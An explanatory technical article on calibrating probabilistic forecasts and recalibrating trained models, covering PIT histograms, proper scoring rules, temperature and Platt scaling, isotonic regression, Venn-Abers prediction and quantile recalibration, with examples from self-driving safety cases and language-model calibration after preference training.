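# Recalibrating predictive models after training, and what it does to safety guarantees

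## What does it mean for a predictive model to be calibrated?

A predictive model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. If a model gives rain a 30% chance on each of a hundred days and it rains on sixty of them, its probabilities are much too low. Recalibration corrects this after training without changing the model itself. An engineer compares the model's probabilities with outcomes in data not used to train the model, then fits a function that turns the original probabilities into corrected ones.

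Calibration is simple to define for a yes-or-no event such as rain. It is harder to define when a model forecasts a number, because the forecasts can then agree with outcomes in several senses, some stronger than others. A safety argument that needs a strong form of agreement can easily end up with a weak one.

A model in a self-driving car might forecast the gap between the car and an obstacle one second from now. If the model is probabilistic, it gives a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible gaps. This shows how uncertain the forecast is, which a single figure such as 12 metres would not. The distribution is usually written as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(y) is the probability that the gap Y is at most y. If F(2) = 0.03, the model gives a 3% chance that the obstacle will be within two metres. Every other probability about the gap can be calculated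 from F. For instance, the probability of a gap between two and five metres is F(5) − F(2).

### From events to numbers

Fix the threshold at two metres and the forecast concerns a yes/no event. Calibration then means that among all the occasions on which the model gives the event probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them:

P(event | model gives p) = p

If the model is calibrated, the gap should narrow to two metres in about three of every hundred moments when it gave a 3% chance of that happening.

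For the gap itself there is a threshold at every distance, and the standard check handles them together through the probability integral transform, or PIT value. This is F(Y), the forecast's cumulative probability at the value that occurred. If the forecast had F(9) = 0.2 and the gap turns out to be nine metres, the PIT value is 0.2. When Y really follows F, and F is continuous and strictly increasing, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1:

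P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

A model is probabilistically calibrated when its probability integral transform (PIT) values, pooled over all its forecasts, are uniform. This means that a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. Its central 90% prediction intervals therefore contain the outcome 90% of the time.

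*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains how to read a histogram of these values. A hump in the middle points to forecasts that are too wide, a U shape often points to forecasts that are too narrow, and a triangle points to bias in one direction. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) uses the variance of the values to measure the first two problems. Uniform values have a variance of 1/12, so a smaller variance means the forecasts are too wide and a larger one means they are too narrow.

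Marginal calibration asks for something else, namely that the average forecast match the overall record. For every distance y,

E[F(y)] = P(Y ≤ y)

To check marginal calibration, one averages the predictive distributions over all the drives and compares the result with the observed distribution of gaps. Very poor forecasts can pass this test on its own. Gneiting and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is normally distributed around μ, itself drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the forecaster centres each forecast on −μ. In the car, this would mean forecasting a long gap whenever a short one is coming, and vice versa. Because μ and −μ are equally likely, the errors cancel in the average and the forecaster is marginally calibrated. The PIT values do reveal the errors in this case.

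The strongest of the common notions is auto-calibration, which Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, write as

F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | F) for every y

The condition "given F" means that, on the occasions when the model issued the distribution F, the outcomes must follow F. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), someone who knows the forecast and nothing else of relevance should therefore use it without correction. Auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration, but the converse holds only in special cases. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent for yes/no outcomes, such as whether it rains.

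### The unfocused forecaster

The best-known example of the gap between these notions is the "unfocused forecaster" of Gneiting and colleagues. As before, μ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. The forecaster knows μ exactly but tosses a coin to set τ to +1 or −1, then issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on μ and one on μ + τ. Every forecast is therefore wrong, with half leaning too high and half too low.

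The PIT values are uniform all the same, and the proof takes a few lines. Measure everything from μ and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The two forecasts are

- Φ₊(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)], which leans high, and
- Φ₋(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)], which leans low.

The second forecast is the first moved down by one unit, so Φ₋(x − 1) = Φ₊(x). For any level p, there is a point x where Φ₊(x) = p. Under the high forecast, the PIT value is at most p when the outcome is at most x, which has true probability Φ(x). Under the low forecast, it is at most p when the outcome is at most x − 1, which has true probability Φ(x − 1). Each forecast comes up half the time, so the overall probability that the PIT value is at most p is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] = Φ₊(x) = p.

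In the car example, suppose the gap is measured in metres, and consider the chance that it is at least two metres shorter than μ. The true probability is about 2.3%. The forecast that leans high gives 1.2%, about half the true value, and the one that leans low gives 9.1%. An engineer who looks only at the pooled PIT histogram sees nothing wrong, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. This is a problem for a safety case, since overestimating the risk at one moment does not protect the passengers at another moment when the risk is underestimated.

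The marginal check does catch this forecaster, whose average forecast is more spread out than the real record. One might hope, then, that passing both tests is enough. Gneiting and Resin showed that it is not, once there are three or more possible outcomes. Suppose the gap can only be near, middle or far, and the model issues three forecasts equally often:

| Forecast (near, middle, far) | What happens when the model issues it |
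|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

These forecasts are both probabilistically and marginally calibrated. (Because the outcomes are discrete, the PIT value needs a random draw to smooth over the jumps in F.) They also pass a check of the probability a safety engineer would care about most, that of "near". When the model gives "near" a 25% chance, the outcome is "near" 25% of the time on average, but that average mixes occasions with a true frequency of 10% and occasions with 40%, which the rest of the forecast would distinguish. Threshold calibration means checking F(t) against outcomes one threshold t at a time. It is stronger than marginal calibration and weaker than auto-calibration.

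Statistical tests for auto-calibration exist, but Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) note in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that auto-calibration is typically hard to assess with diagnostic tools, and that practitioners usually check conditions it would imply. A claim that a model of a continuous quantity is calibrated is often about pooled PIT values, so it is worth asking whether that is what was checked.

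### Sharpness and scoring rules

Even auto-calibration does not guarantee that a forecast is useful. A forecaster who ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, normal with mean 0 and variance 2, is auto-calibrated. Meteorologists call this the climatological forecast. In the car, the equivalent is a model that gives the same distribution of gaps every second, whatever the sensors show.

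Such a forecast lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the predictive distribution. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes, so a very sharp forecast can be completely wrong. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed looking for the sharpest forecasts subject to calibration.

Scoring rules measure both qualities in one number. A scoring rule S(P, y) is a penalty for having issued the distribution P when y occurred. It is proper if a forecaster who believes in the distribution Q can expect no lower penalty from issuing anything else:

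S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

where S(P, Q) is the average penalty for P when outcomes follow Q. It is strictly proper if only Q itself reaches the minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the theory, and three of their examples matter most for recalibration.

- The Brier score is for yes/no events: (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.
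- The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or for a continuous quantity the density, that the forecast gave to the value that occurred.
- The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is for numbers: CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise.

The Brier score is proper because, if the event has true probability q, the expected penalty for a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p = q. The CRPS is the Brier score for the event "the gap is at most x", integrated over every threshold x. It is in the units of the forecast, here metres, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single point. The logarithmic score is harsher because it gives an enormous penalty when the forecast assigned almost no density to the outcome, and one such case can dominate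 an average.

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts for each of their forecasters. Three of them, with lower scores being better:

| Forecaster | Auto-calibrated? | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (knows μ and uses it) | yes | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Unfocused | no | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | yes | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

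Coverage barely distinguishes the three forecasters, but both scores do. Both also rank the unfocused forecaster above the climatological one, although only the climatological one is auto-calibrated, because rough knowledge of μ improves the scores more than calibration without any knowledge of μ. A good score therefore does not prove that a forecaster is calibrated. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a score is partly a choice about which errors matter.

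### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the probabilities of a trained model without changing the model itself. The engineer runs the model on a calibration set, which is data held out from training, and fits a recalibration map from the model's probabilities to corrected ones. For example, if the model gave a 10% chance of a gap under two metres at 2,000 moments in the calibration set, and the gap fell below two metres in 300 of them, the map should send 0.10 to about 0.15. In use, the map adjusts each forecast the model produces. The calibration data are held out because a model usually fits its own training data better than new data, so a map fitted to the training data would correct too little.

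For a yes/no event, the ideal map replaces each predicted probability p with the true frequency of the event given p, which is how Gneiting and Resin define the "recalibrated version" of a forecast. For a whole distribution, the corresponding map would replace each forecast F with the distribution that outcomes follow when the model issues F, and its output would be auto-calibrated. But a model of gaps may never issue exactly the same F twice, which leaves no set of matching cases from which to estimate that distribution. Practical methods therefore have to fit something simpler, and their guarantees are correspondingly weaker.

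(The vocabulary can mislead here. As Allen and colleagues remark, some fields use "calibration" for the repair itself.)

### Guarantees that rest on a model

The quality of a model's probabilities would matter a great deal in guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot give high confidence in a dangerous system, since testers may miss a failure. Their scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification. The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

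In their driving example, the specification is a rulebook for the car, and the world model covers other road users, the weather and the car's own components. They expect parts of that model to be probabilistic and learned from data. A typical learned part would be a transition model, which gives the probability distribution over next states for each state and action. The forecast of the gap is a small part of such a model.

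The certificate holds relative to the world model. If the model gives a two-metre gap a probability of 1.2% and the real figure is 2.3%, the bound can be too low even if the verifier's reasoning is flawless. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification over n steps in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps but only 37% over a thousand, which is less than two minutes of driving at ten steps a second. For the bound to be 99.9% over a thousand steps, ε would have to be about one in a million.

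They also want the car to monitor at run time whether the model's assumptions still hold, and to fall back on a simpler backup system if they do not. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can represent its own uncertainty, and that any approach to safe AI relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. That seems right, but somebody still has to supply the ε, and the learned probabilities have to be reliable enough for the proof that depends on them.

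Recalibration is an obvious candidate for improving those probabilities, since it takes little compute and needs no retraining. Whether a safety guarantee can rest on the corrected model depends on two conditions. First, the corrected model must still be a single consistent probability model, so that a proof can apply to it. A map that adjusts probabilities one at a time may make them incoherent, meaning that together they violate the laws of probability. Second, a correction learned from ordinary driving must also hold for rare collisions. This requires tail calibration, which means predicting the right frequency and severity of outcomes beyond a high threshold.

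## How do temperature scaling and isotonic regression correct class probabilities?

A classifier chooses among a fixed set of categories and gives each a probability. A self-driving car's camera system might give an object ahead a 94% chance of being a vehicle, 5% a cyclist and 2% a pedestrian (figures rounded). Temperature scaling and isotonic regression are the two best-known ways to recalibrate such a model. Temperature scaling fits a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme together. Isotonic regression fits a curve from old probabilities to new ones, which can take almost any shape as long as it never goes down. Most of the two methods' strengths and failures come from this difference in flexibility.

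### Temperature scaling

A neural network classifier computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by a positive number T first:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, doubling the temperature has this effect:

| | Vehicle | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
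|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (the original model) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities towards equality, and one below 1 moves them towards certainty. Their order never changes, so the classifier's top choice and its accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that you can get the same result without the logits by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the example, the odds of vehicle against cyclist fall from 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, the square root of the original odds.

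Many people know temperature as a setting that makes a chatbot's text more or less varied. The formula is the same, but there someone picks T by hand. For recalibration, an engineer runs the trained network over the calibration set, keeps the logits, and finds the T that minimises the average logarithmic score, or log loss:

L(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

where p(yᵢ) is the corrected probability of the class that case i turned out to belong to.

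Suppose a two-class detector always gives its chosen class a logit 4 higher than the other class's, which corresponds to a confidence of 98%, but it is right in only 90 of 100 calibration cases. The log loss is lowest when the corrected confidence is 90%. Temperature scaling divides the logit gap by T, so 4/T must equal ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which makes T about 1.8.

Real classifiers vary in confidence from case to case, but the temperature T is still easy to fit. Mattei and Loureiro proved that the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum whenever the calibration set contains at least one error. At that minimum, the model's actual average loss equals the average loss it would have if its corrected probabilities were right. Temperature scaling ensures only that these averages match, so a detector that is overconfident at night and underconfident by day can meet this condition and still give wrong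 probabilities at both times.

The method breaks down if the calibration set contains no errors. If the detector above had been right in all 100 cases, the loss would keep falling as T approached zero, pushing the probability of each predicted class towards 1. But a detector with a 3% error rate makes no mistakes in 100 cases about one time in twenty. A small calibration set can therefore make a model more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence, or regularising the fit slightly. The first option seems sensible for a safety application, at least when overconfidence is the main worry.

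### Platt scaling and its larger relatives

Platt scaling adds a second parameter. For a yes/no event with logit z, its corrected probability is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

The slope a scales each logit, as 1/T does, and b shifts every logit up or down. The shift matters when a model is biased towards one answer. Suppose events that the model gives a 50% probability happen only 20% of the time. A probability of 50% corresponds to a logit of zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero, so temperature scaling cannot correct the error. Platt scaling can correct it with b = ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4.

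According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox used the one-parameter version as a test in 1958, fitting the multiplier on the logits and checking whether it differed from 1.

With K classes, the full extension is matrix scaling, which replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix and b is a list of K shifts. It has K² + K parameters, or 10,100 for a hundred classes. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of W and has 2K parameters. Matrix scaling's flexibility lets it correct errors specific to one class, such as mistaking cyclists for pedestrians, but the correction may also change which class has the highest probability. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this kind that never changes the top class.

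### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling assumes that the right correction has a particular S-shaped form. Isotonic regression assumes only that it never decreases. Given model probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, it finds the non-decreasing function f with the lowest total Brier score:

Σᵢ (f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves the isotonic regression problem exactly. For example, six calibration cases might have model probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, respectively.

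1. Start with the outcomes themselves as the fitted values.
2. Look for a value that is higher than the one to its right. Here the third value is 1 and the fourth is 0.
3. Replace the two with their average, which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
4. If the new block is lower than the block to its left, merge those too. Repeat until no value exceeds the next. Here there is nothing left to merge.

The result is a step function. A new case with a model probability of 0.35 gets a corrected probability of 0.5, one at 0.08 gets exactly 0, and one at 0.95 gets exactly 1.

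These zeros and ones also appear with larger calibration sets. The zeros that come before the first event have nothing higher to their left and nothing lower to their right, so the algorithm leaves them unchanged. Every case scored below the lowest-scored event in the calibration set therefore gets a corrected probability of zero. If the event is a collision and the model ranks cases at all sensibly, that may include most ordinary driving. The zero can rest on very little evidence, only two cases in the example. If even one event occurs in a case with a corrected probability of zero, the log loss is infinite.

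Isotonic regression is perfectly calibrated on the calibration set because the corrected probability within each block equals the fraction of cases in which the event happened. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, call this in-sample calibration and show that every procedure with this property sorts cases into bins and averages the outcomes in each. They stress that the property holds for the cases used in the fit but is not guaranteed for the next one.

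The method also depends on the model ranking cases correctly. If riskier cases get lower scores over some range, the algorithm can only assign every case in that range the same average probability. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that, apart from ties, a non-decreasing map leaves the available alarm rules unchanged. Any rule like "brake if the corrected probability exceeds 5%" is equivalent to some threshold on the original score.

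With more than two classes, engineers usually fit a separate isotonic map for each class against all the others, then divide each output by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. The division can undo some of the calibration, and the separate maps can change which class has the highest probability.

### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction modifies isotonic regression so that it has a guarantee for new cases. Vovk and Petej introduced it in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012), partly because earlier work had found that plain isotonic regression sometimes calibrates poorly. Its drawback is that it returns two probabilities instead of one.

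The method adds the new case to the calibration set, first with an assumed outcome of 0 and then with an assumed outcome of 1. Each time, it fits isotonic regression and takes the fitted value for the new case. For example, a new case with a model probability of 0.20 would rank third when added to the six cases above.

- With outcome 0, the sequence is 0, 0, **0**, 1, 0, 1, 1. The fitted value for the new case is p₀ = 0.
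- With outcome 1, the sequence is 0, 0, **1**, 1, 0, 1, 1. The algorithm merges the third, fourth and fifth values, which gives p₁ = 2/3.

Plain isotonic regression would have given this case a probability of zero. The Venn-Abers interval runs from 0 to 0.67, which much better reflects what six observations can support.

The guarantee needs the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. Suppose an engineer already knew the true outcome Y and added the new case with that label. In the enlarged set, isotonic regression is calibrated in-sample, so among cases with a fitted value of v, a fraction v are events. By exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any member of the set. Given a fitted value of v, it is therefore an event with probability v. The engineer doesn't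 know Y, but has tried both possibilities, so one of the two answers must be this calibrated value:

P(Y = 1 | p_Y) = p_Y

This holds for any sample size, classifier and data distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents it alongside conformal prediction, a family of methods that use exchangeability to produce sets or thresholds with a known error rate.

The guarantee is that one of the two numbers is calibrated, but which one depends on the outcome, so nobody can tell in advance. The interval between them is also not a confidence interval for the true risk. If 1,000 calibration cases include no events and a new case scores below all of them, the interval is 0 to 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Yet if every case had a risk of 0.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no events in 1,000 cases. The guarantee does imply that p₁, averaged over all cases, is at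 least the overall event rate, because p₁ is never lower than the calibrated value.

Many applications need a single number. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives a formula derived from a worst-case argument:

p = (p₀ + p₁)/2 + (p₁ − p₀)(1/2 − (p₀ + p₁)/2)

This moves the midpoint of the interval towards one half, and moves it further when the interval is wide. In the example, the result is 0.44. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado caution that such guarantees often apply to the whole interval and may not hold once the interval is reduced to one probability.

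As the calibration set grows, Venn-Abers calibration differs less from isotonic regression. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the interval narrows, and *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds that each prediction within it becomes calibrated individually. Fitting two regressions for every new case is slow, but faster versions have existed since *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015).

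Exchangeability is the harder problem in driving data, because successive moments of one drive resemble each other far more than moments from different drives do. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) applies both isotonic regression and Venn-Abers prediction to forecasts of whether a driver is about to change lane. It states that the Venn-Abers guarantee does not strictly hold here, but keeps the interval as a useful indication of uncertainty.

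### What a finite calibration set can guarantee

No method can give a single probability that is exactly calibrated on new cases, whatever the data, because that would require knowing the true distribution. According to Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel, Gupta and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for yes/no events, even approximate calibration is impossible without assumptions about the distribution unless the predictor's outputs fall into a countable set of values. Binning methods meet this condition, but temperature and Platt scaling do not because their outputs vary continuously. Any guarantee for these two scaling methods therefore has to assume something about the shape of the true correction.

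Each bin needs a lot of data, though. Estimating a frequency near 10% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 cases in one bin, whereas temperature scaling uses every case in the calibration set to fit the temperature.

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel introduce an interval that contains a calibrated prediction with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This coverage holds for any sample size if the data are exchangeable. The method extends the Venn-Abers idea to numerical outcomes, and they test it on a very unbalanced set of motor insurance claims.

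A different kind of result bounds the average error of a smooth recalibration map. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, measure the strongest association between the forecast errors and any slowly varying function of the forecast. For one regularised method that can serve as a recalibration map (kernel ridge regression with a Laplace kernel), they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ this error is at most

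√(λ + e) + 6(3αΛ + 2)/√n + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

Here λ is the strength of the regularisation, e is how far the fit falls short of the optimum, α and Λ limit the size of the fitted function, and n is the number of independent cases. The bound shrinks slowly as n grows. Its middle term alone exceeds 12/√n, which is 0.12 for 10,000 cases, and reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 1.4 million cases. The actual error may be far smaller, but a verifier can use only what has been proved. The bound also concerns an average over all forecasts, and a rare, dangerous situation contributes very little to that average.

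### How the methods compare

| Method | Numbers to fit | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Little, but it must include some errors | Gets one average right and misses errors specific to a class or situation |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Little, with both outcomes present | The true correction does not have the assumed shape |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | Many cases of every class | Overfits the calibration set |
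| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Hundreds of cases in each range of scores | Returns exact zeros and ones on thin evidence |
| Venn-Abers prediction | Two isotonic fits per new case | The same as isotonic regression | The interval is too wide to use where data are sparse |

The classic comparison of these methods is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). They found that the image and text classifiers of the time were much more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident. Their explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training data correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

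They measured this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by the confidence in the top class, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. Some of their results, in percent:

| Data and network | Before | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet 110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
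| ImageNet images, ResNet 152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.77 | did not converge |
| Car models, ResNet 50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 4.29 | 10.50 |
| Reuters news, averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

In "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks", temperature scaling did surprisingly well with a single parameter, which made it the standard method. Part of the explanation is that isotonic regression had little data for each class. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and the calibration set had 5,000 images, so each class's isotonic map had only about fifty positive examples. On a yes/no sentiment task, which has only two classes, isotonic regression had a slightly lower calibration error than temperature scaling (1.65% against 1.84%). Simple binning also beat temperature scaling on the car images. The Reuters model was already well calibrated, and every method in the paper's table made it slightly worse.

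ECE measures calibration only for the class the model ranks first. In the camera example, it would include the 94% for "vehicle" and leave out the 2% for "pedestrian", which temperature scaling may make several times larger. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that the small probabilities are calibrated, and a safety case often depends on them.

### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, since at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training on large amounts of text minimises the log loss, a proper scoring rule, which gives some reason to expect good calibration at this stage. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that this calibration extends to the meaning of whole answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and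 took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. For models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters with no further training, this confidence matched accuracy well, provided they answered directly.

Training may already calibrate a model, because a model that was right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident could reduce its loss with a simple adjustment, which training should have found. This argument applies only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. It often can't when it reasons step by step first, and calibration did break down in that case. Only one of the argument's three steps has a full proof, but the experiments agree with the argument's predictions.

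Calibration also got worse in models trained further with reinforcement learning. Most chatbots go through preference training, which steers them towards answers that people prefer. The two main kinds are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on the small open model Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the correct answer, produced well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse, even though DPO's chosen answers were the same labels used in supervised fine-tuning.

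The DPO formula suggests why. At its optimum, the log odds of one answer over another are

(log odds in the original model) + (log odds of the preference)/β

where β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *Know When You're Wrong* used β = 0.05, which multiplies the second term by twenty. A 60 to 40 preference has log odds of about 0.4, which becomes 8.1, and that alone corresponds to odds of more than 3,000 to 1. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, but it pushes in this direction. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call the effect preference collapse and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

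The formula also suggests that one temperature should help without repairing everything, because dividing by T shrinks both terms when only the second needs it. Two sets of measurements bear on this, both using the same four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues fitted T on a mixture of three question sets, then tested it on the same mixture and on a fourth set of science questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tried a harder transfer, from general instructions (the Alpaca dataset) to multiple-choice exams. The table gives ECE in percent, before and after temperature scaling:

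| Model | Xiao and colleagues, same mixture | Xiao and colleagues, new question set | Jin and colleagues, instructions to exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 → 11.3 | 12.1 → 6.8 | 17.8 → 25.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 → 6.0 | 8.5 → 2.2 | 5.8 → 9.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.6 → 6.7 | 13.3 → 11.6 | 11.2 → 6.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 → 8.0 | 13.2 → 9.9 | 33.5 → 27.4 |

On familiar questions, a single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error. It also helped every model on the new science questions, though it helped OLMo only slightly. A temperature fitted on a different kind of task made calibration worse for two of the four models.

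The exact figures should be treated with some caution, partly because both groups chose these models for their poor calibration. Xiao and colleagues mention that the official Llama 3.1 model did reasonably well in their tests. The results in the two papers, which share several authors, also differ on how far the error can be reduced. When Jin and colleagues fitted and tested the temperature on the same kind of exam questions, the remaining error was only 2.2% to 5.9%, clearly better than in the earlier paper. The fine-tuning method that Xiao and colleagues proposed as an improvement on temperature scaling had an error of 2.4% to 6.5% in their own tests but about 24% in Jin and colleagues' tests. Differences in the questions and the fitting procedure evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

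All of this concerns single-letter answers, where the classes are A, B, C and D. In free text, temperature acts on each token separately, and Mattei and Loureiro warn that raising it does not necessarily make the model less certain about the text as a whole.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the model itself should change, and propose a form of fine-tuning that favours less concentrated predictions. In the transfer to exams, this reduced the calibration error of all four models, with Mistral's falling from 33.5% to 8.2%. But it also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, whereas temperature scaling never lowers accuracy.

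## How are forecasts of continuous quantities recalibrated?

A forecast of a continuous quantity is a whole distribution, so recalibrating it means correcting more than a short list of class probabilities. Quantile recalibration keeps the model's distribution but changes the probabilities attached to its quantiles. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should stay below 95% of the time. Ensemble model output statistics, a method from weather forecasting, replaces the forecast with a normal distribution whose centre and width depend on the original. It can widen a narrow forecast by more than a wide one, which quantile recalibration can't do. Most criticism of quantile recalibration is about this limitation.

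### Quantile recalibration

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) extended recalibration by isotonic regression from yes/no events to continuous quantities in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. Their method uses probability integral transform (PIT) values, which are uniformly distributed if the model is probabilistically calibrated.

1. Run the model on the n cases of the calibration set and compute each PIT value Fᵢ(yᵢ).
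2. For each level p, find the observed frequency, which is the share of PIT values that are at most p.
3. Fit a non-decreasing map R from the stated levels to the observed frequencies.
4. For a new forecast F, report R(F(y)) in place of F(y).

Suppose only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile. Then R(0.95) = 0.80, so recalibration relabels the model's 95% quantile as the 80% quantile. If a new forecast has its 95% quantile at 15 metres, the corrected chance of a gap longer than 15 metres is 20% instead of 5%.

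A model with normal forecasts would produce roughly these figures if its stated standard deviations were half the size they should be. In that case R(p) = Φ(½Φ⁻¹(p)), which maps 0.95 to 0.795 and raises a 3% chance of a gap under two metres to 17%. The corrected 95% quantile is the model's original 99.95% quantile.

The proof that the method works takes one line. If R(p) is the true probability that a PIT value is at most p, and R is continuous and strictly increasing, then

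P(R(F(Y)) ≤ R(p)) = P(F(Y) ≤ p) = R(p)

so the corrected PIT values are uniform. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the forecasts or the errors. In practice the engineer has to estimate R from independent cases, and with 100 of them the figure of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points.

Isotonic regression does not smooth out this noise. As Utpala and Rai (2020) point out in *Quantile Regularization*, the observed frequencies already rise with p, so the fitted map passes through all of them. The corrected cumulative distribution then has kinks and its density has jumps, which causes trouble for any later calculation that uses the density, such as the logarithmic score.

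Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight standard datasets. They measured calibration error as the sum of the squared gaps between stated levels and observed frequencies. For a Bayesian neural network, recalibration reduced this error on all eight datasets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, the error fell on six datasets and rose slightly on two. In these experiments they fitted the recalibration map on the training set and reported no significant overfitting. However, they advise fitting the map on separate data, and a safety case should do the same.

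They also used a recalibrated network as a transition model. It forecast daily demand for a perishable grocery item, and a planning algorithm used the forecasts to decide how much to order. The average profit per store was $61,690, compared with $60,894 and $60,082 for two other ways of estimating uncertainty. The comparison leaves out the same network without recalibration, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from recalibration.

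The same method works for a model that gives only a single number. The engineer replaces F(y) with the error, y minus the forecast, and counts how often errors of each size occur. The resulting distribution is calibrated but has the same width for every forecast.

### Ensemble model output statistics

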